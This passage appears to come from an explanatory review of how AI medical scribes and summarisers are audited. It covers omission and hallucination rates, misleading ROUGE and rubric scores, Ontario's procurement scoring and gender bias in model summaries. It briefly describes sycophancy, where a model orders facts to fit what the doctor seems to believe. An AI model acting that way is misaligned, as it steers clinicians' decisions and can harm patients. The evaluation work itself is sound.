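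The products matter too. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, the same reviewers applied the same rules to both scribes, yet the share of errors that were omissions differed by 29 percentage points. Some of that gap reflects extra misplaced text in product B's notes, because additional errors of other kinds reduce the share that are omissions.

The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem. It was 18% at Davis and 15.4% in the census, although the census figure would have been higher under a more lenient standard. A hospital choosing a scribe should ask for this number instead of the share of errors, and for the rule used to decide what a note should contain.

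### Comparisons with human writers

An error rate for AI is hard to interpret without one for the people it would replace. Fox and colleagues say the largest comparison of AI scribes on shared cases is by Reddy and colleagues (2026). This appears to be the blinded study led by the Veterans Health Administration, in which 30 raters used a modified PDQI-9 to score notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. The AI scribes' notes scored lower in every category.

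*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm et al., 2025) compared notes by Suki's AI scribe with notes that specialists in five fields wrote from recordings of the same 97 patient visits. Two clinicians rated each note. The raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes.

The specialists wrote their notes from recordings of other people's visits, so true details from memory or the chart are unlikely to explain the 20%. Either the specialists made a fair number of mistakes or the raters were strict. The raters also answered only yes or no, so a note with one trivial invention counted the same as a note with five dangerous ones.

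*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physicians' and a model's narratives of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed the narratives without knowing which were the model's. They liked the two kinds about equally, but the model's had more errors and a higher average score for potential harm, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the model's additional errors were omissions and inaccuracies, and that hallucinations were equally likely in both kinds of narrative.

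A study at NYU Langone Health, *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), gave residents limited time to improve drafts written by physicians or by a model built into the record system. The residents edited a smaller share of the AI text. Attending physicians then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents may have edited the AI drafts less because those drafts needed fewer changes in style and organization, or because the residents trusted fluent text too much.

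AI came closer to the human standard in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, often because it left out less. One AI error was a false explanation that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the patient had tolerated the starting dose and hadn't yet had the repeat blood test.

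The newborn study is the only one of these in which AI clearly made fewer errors, and it is also the only one in which a model graded its own output. In the San Francisco study, the physicians' narratives came from routine care and still had fewer errors than the AI's. This counts against the idea that AI beats doctors' hurried everyday writing and loses only to doctors who write carefully for a study. But the 100 hospital stays in that study lasted only three to six days, and a model might have more of an advantage over a tired doctor reading a month of notes.

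### Which findings recur

Most of the audits, whatever their design, found errors about medicines and allergies. These were the largest group of errors in the 2026 census and the most common kind that Anderson and colleagues found, and all five scribes made them. Many began when speech recognition transcribed a drug's name incorrectly. They also accounted for five of the 13 most harmful errors. In the newborn summaries, medicines were one of the worst sections for both the AI and the clinicians, even though no speech recognition was involved.

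Several audits also found that AI filled gaps with plausible details. GPT-4 guessed at the blanks in the San Francisco emergency notes, and commercial scribes supplied names that nobody could hear. The 2026 census and the audit by Anderson and colleagues both found notes that gave the wrong sex for the patient and notes that left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated aloud. Access to the patient's record won't help when a diagnosis or an examination finding exists only in the conversation.

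Another recurring result is that the same input doesn't reliably produce the same mistakes:

- ChatGPT-4 reported only 53% of the key facts correctly in all three of its attempts at the same transcript.
- All five scribes in the Anderson audit correctly recorded 35.8% of the key facts. Only 4.3% of the facts defeated all five, so most of the facts that one scribe missed were within reach of another.
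- When Bodanki and colleagues generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.
- In the 2026 census, the team found 330 combinations of a consultation and a broad type of error. Two or more scribes made that type of error in just 45 of them.

Clinicians can therefore learn to be suspicious of what a scribe writes about medicines, but they can't assume it will get a particular fact right because it did so last time. Auditors who generate each text only once will miss some of the errors the system could make. The setting may matter as much as the product. Fox and colleagues cite an NHS evaluation of four scribes in acute care, in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow but not with the choice of scribe.

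The safest part of the text differed between audits. ChatGPT-4 did best on the objective section of its notes (examination and test results), getting a median of 87% of the facts correct. But when GPT-4 summarised emergency visits, it left out the most from the physical examination, and nearly half of the hallucinations in the Japanese summaries concerned physical function. A doctor's spoken findings may be easy to copy into a note, while summarising requires choosing from a long list of written findings or a series of measurements.

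The audits also differ on whether hallucinations are more dangerous than omissions. At Davis, physicians gave a grade of 4 or 5 to 22% of the hallucinations and 11% of the omissions, and Asgari and colleagues found that hallucinations were more often major than omissions were. In the emergency summaries, hallucinations had the lowest average harm score, 0.42 out of 7, against 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Invented advice to see a family doctor is usually harmless, which may explain the low average, but the most dangerous error in those summaries was a hallucination. Of the 13 most harmful errors that Anderson and colleagues found, nine (69%) were omissions, slightly less than the omissions' share of all errors.

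## What average scores conceal

Hallucinations in GPT-4's emergency summaries had a low average harm score, which hid the most dangerous error in the set. Averages of word overlap, quality ratings or checklist scores can hide such errors too.

### Word overlap

Suppose a clinician wrote this about a patient with arthritis:

> She has no known allergy to penicillin. She should take methotrexate 10 mg once a week and return for a blood test in a fortnight.

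An AI draft changes two words, so that it says the patient has *a* known allergy and should take methotrexate once a *day*. Taking this drug daily instead of weekly can be fatal. The clinician's text has 25 words, and the draft contains 23 of them, so ROUGE-1 is 23 ÷ 25 = 0.92. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Each wrong word breaks two of the 24 pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83.

Two other drafts do worse:

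| Draft | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed allergy and daily methotrexate | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Second sentence copied exactly, allergy sentence left out | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| "No penicillin allergy. Methotrexate 10 mg weekly. Blood test in two weeks." | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The scores rank the drafts in exactly the wrong order. Some software uses a version of ROUGE that also accounts for the draft's length, which raises the short correct note's score to 0.49 but leaves the dangerous draft's at 0.92. Errors affect the score less in a longer text. Two wrong words in a 235-word summary would lower ROUGE-1 by less than 0.01.

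Asgari and colleagues criticise ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore for measuring surface similarity. BLEU is related to ROUGE and comes from machine translation, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of words. BERTScore should be fairer to the short note because it can give credit for "weekly" in place of "once a week". But it also averages over all the words, so one wrong word still has little effect.

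### Quality scales

Clinicians who rate a note read it for meaning, so they are more likely to notice the methotrexate error. But an error they notice may barely affect the score.

In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six AI scribes used in Canadian primary care. They played each one recordings of four simulated visits and compared its notes with a transcript, detailed case notes and a physician's note. Four researchers rated the notes as poor (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on seven qualities, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and organisation, and averaged the ratings.

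Three scribes were rated excellent overall and three good, but all six left things out. In one visit, three scribes omitted relevant information about the patient's diet. The researchers still gave them a good rating because the information could be elsewhere in the patient's chart, and two of the three were rated excellent overall. Another scribe was rated good even though it consistently left out new details of patients' social history that bore directly on their illness. Because those details were new, they wouldn't have been elsewhere in the chart.

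Ha and colleagues used "excellent" to mean strong compared with the other scribes, so an excellent scribe could still make errors. Their definition of comprehensiveness requires a note without omissions, but averaging weakens this requirement. A note that scored 1 for comprehensiveness and 3 for the other six qualities would average 2.7, closer to excellent than to good. The published error table lists only whether each kind of error occurred at least once, so readers can't tell a scribe with one omission from one with twenty.

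One of the excellent scribes also attributed statements to the patient that came from a third speaker the researchers had added to the recordings. In a real clinic, this error could put somebody else's symptoms in a patient's notes. It didn't lower the scribe's rating for note quality, because the team scored the test separately under technical performance.

Averaging across qualities can also make two texts with opposite faults look alike. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of cases for clinician-written summaries, but only 40.5% for AI-written ones. The AI summaries were better at avoiding omissions. A doctor might prefer the clinicians' summaries with two minutes before the next patient, but the AI's when taking over a complicated case.

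Like average scores, general satisfaction can conceal omissions. Ten physicians commented on chart summaries for Kahl and colleagues, and their feedback was mostly positive even though they often reported missing information.

### Rubric benchmarks

A rubric scores a text on a list of specific criteria, each worth a number of points, instead of on broad qualities. A language model usually marks the text. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a serious error lowers the score. It used answers to medical questions, not notes about patients, but rubrics for clinical notes can work the same way.

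1. OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from three medical benchmarks: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.
2. Two models decided which of 13 types of error could apply to each answer. The types included wrong doses, missed contraindications and omitted safety instructions.
3. Another model inserted one error and left the rest of the answer alone. Software checked the edit, and an LLM judge checked that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or management.
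4. A grader model scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their judgements, the error would have changed the patient's diagnosis or management.

On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score. Farrow and colleagues used the same paired measure as the tests of LLM judges on altered notes, in which 0.5 is chance and ties count as half. HealthBench did best with 0.599, which means the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was near chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so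 its criteria are less likely to cover the altered fact.

On HealthBench, the original answer usually beat the version containing an error for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the reviewers agreed strongly that they matter. Rubric writers can foresee that a model might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, but they can't list every number it might get wrong or every false statement it might add.

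The team tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each type of error, caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second was to split each answer into claims and look each one up online. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those answers for errors, so some of these flags may have been correct.

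A fact sheet is a rubric too, and it misses added errors for the same reason.

### Totals in the prompt experiments

Counting errors avoids the problem of rating a whole text, but a total can still hide which errors a change has introduced. The prompt experiments by Asgari and colleagues illustrate when this matters. Each row covers 25 notes by GPT-4:

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
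|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt, revised | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Facts extracted first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Form-filling prompt, revised | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Any total would rank the first three rows the same way, because the revision reduced all three counts and extracting the facts first raised them all. Why the revision helped is less clear. The team aimed to change one thing at a time, but the original and revised prompts differ in their template, style rules and warnings. The revised prompt also dropped a line telling the model that every decision was a matter of life or death. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could also be chance.

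Counting only hallucinations can hide large differences in omissions. The first version of the form-filling prompt produced four hallucinations of any severity, against nine for the original structured prompt, so a vendor who tracked hallucinations alone would have considered it safer. But it left out 61 major items, compared with 24 for the original. The revised version had no major omissions, yet the same vendor would have seen almost no improvement, because hallucinations fell only from four to three.

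The two best prompts also differ in the kinds of errors they produce. The revised form has one more major hallucination than the revised structured prompt but ten fewer major omissions. Most hospitals would probably choose the form, but they should read the three hallucinations first, because one of them could be worse than all ten omissions.

The team's clinicians also wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Saying only that AI notes contain more or fewer errors than clinicians' notes would hide this difference.

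### Ontario's procurement score

Ontario used a single total score to help decide which AI scribes to recommend to doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, invited vendors to apply for a list of approved products. Vendors first declared that they met the basic requirements. They were then scored out of 530 points and needed 371 for approval.

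To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits. The vendors ran their own scribes and returned the notes, which medical professionals then assessed. All 20 approved scribes had made errors:

- Nine fabricated content. Some notes included a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others said "no masses found" although the recordings contained nothing about masses.
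- Twelve recorded incorrect information, naming a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

Omissions were the most common problem, but the report's summary chart shows six scribes with incomplete information. Anyone who looked only at the chart would conclude that omissions were the least common problem.

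These results hardly affected the total:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| All criteria, including others | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up less than 4% of a vendor's total score, while local presence, such as having headquarters in the province, counted for eight times as much. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor with the average total would still have passed if it had scored zero for its notes.

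The test may also have made the scribes look better than they are. Vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but nobody watched them produce the notes, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended live demonstrations, more weight for accuracy and minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to introduce minimum scores and consider live demonstrations, but rejected the change in weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave accuracy enough weight.

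Critics objected that the tools were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk says it is not news that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that the report covers an old procurement, not current use. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, makes a similar point and adds that physicians are responsible for checking each note.

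The minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, said the errors occurred only in testing and that practitioners would always review the notes, according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, replied that the scribes were already in use. Her doctor had used one during a recent visit, and she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

As the critics say, the test can't establish how often today's scribes make mistakes. Two visits per vendor were too few to measure this even in 2024. But the 2026 census of three commercial scribes found that newer products still make errors. The scoring is also a problem regardless of the tools' age, because a new scribe that named the wrong drug could have passed just as easily.

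Whether review catches errors depends on what doctors do in practice. One geriatrician told Glauser that an AI scribe had recorded a patient as abstaining from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week, and that he had corrected the error immediately. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to check their notes, but scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had.

### Differences between patient groups

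An average over all patients can look acceptable even if the software works badly for some of them. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 4% of notes for most patients, but in 24% for the one patient in ten who needs an interpreter. The overall rate is 6%, and a small audit might include only a few interpreted visits. Ontario's vendors had to describe how they controlled bias, but they didn't have to submit any test results. The province's auditor general warned that scribes could misunderstand people with unfamiliar accents.

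Comparing error rates between groups is difficult because their medical needs may also differ. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) solved this by changing only the patient's gender. The source texts described the care needs of 617 older people in London. Rickman used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each, and excluded texts that wouldn't make sense for both, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

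Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Its summaries used about 5% more words for physical health problems when the patient was a man, and 8% more for mental health. These differences are modest, but some pairs of summaries differed strikingly. In one pair, based on the same record, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men.

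An audit that looked only for hallucinations would have missed the differences between Gemma's summaries for women and men, which came mainly from what it left out of the women's summaries and how it worded the rest. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms in the summaries by all four models and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women partly because they played down women's needs, so an automatic tone score would also have been misleading. The correlation between the study's two tone measures was only 0.09.

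The study didn't test whether these summaries would change anyone's care. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in 2024, and the other two models in 2019. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's response that Gemma had since reached its third generation. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models, but a hospital could repeat the method on any product. It could also swap the patient's ethnicity or first language, provided the rest of the record still made sense.

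### Accurate sentences in a misleading summary

Some of Gemma's summaries would be hard to fault if each sentence were checked separately. One described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The version describing a woman said that, despite her limitations, she was independent and could maintain her personal care. Both descriptions could be true of the same person, but a care manager would probably arrange help for the man first.

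A summary can mislead even without leaving anything out. In this invented example, a man comes to hospital with chest pain, and a model writes two summaries of his chart:

> A. He has had panic attacks for six years. He came in with chest pain three times last year, and each time the tests were normal and he improved with reassurance. He once had a blood clot in his lung.

> B. He once had a blood clot in his lung. He came in with chest pain three times last year. Each time the tests were normal and he improved with reassurance. He has had panic attacks for six years.

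A and B contain the same facts, so a reviewer would find no omissions when checking them against a fact sheet and no hallucinations when checking each sentence. But a tired doctor may think first of panic after reading A and of another clot after reading B. The model might be more likely to write A if the doctor had asked about the patient's anxiety. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user seems to believe.

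In a 2024 JAMA viewpoint, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan worried that errors in AI-generated summaries could affect clinicians' decisions without FDA oversight, according to Healthcare Innovation. EHRIntelligence reports that they call for standards that go beyond accuracy and include stress tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors. They also want clinical tests of the tools' harms and benefits before the tools become widely available.

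A hospital could run a simple test of this kind itself. One group of doctors would read only the summary, another would read the full chart, and both would say what they would do next. If the first group more often chose to send the man home without checking for a clot, the summary would be unsafe even though every sentence was accurate. The test takes longer than checking facts and needs several doctors per case, because doctors disagree even when they read the same chart. It would make most sense for summaries used for urgent decisions.

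### What averages are good for

Averages work best for comparing versions of one system on the same texts. If a vendor updates its model and the average number of omissions per note doubles, the hospital knows something has gone wrong before anyone has read the notes closely. But a stable average doesn't show that nothing has gone wrong, because the update may have replaced trivial errors with dangerous ones.

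Reviewers can also use unusually low word-overlap or rubric scores to decide what to read first, but they still need to read some high-scoring texts, because the draft with daily methotrexate would score highly. Quality scales measure things that doctors have good reason to care about but an error count leaves out, such as whether a note is well organised or too long.

To judge safety, a hospital needs separate counts of major omissions and major hallucinations, the results for each group of patients, and the text of the worst errors. If it also wants a total score, it can set a minimum for accuracy that points for other criteria cannot offset.
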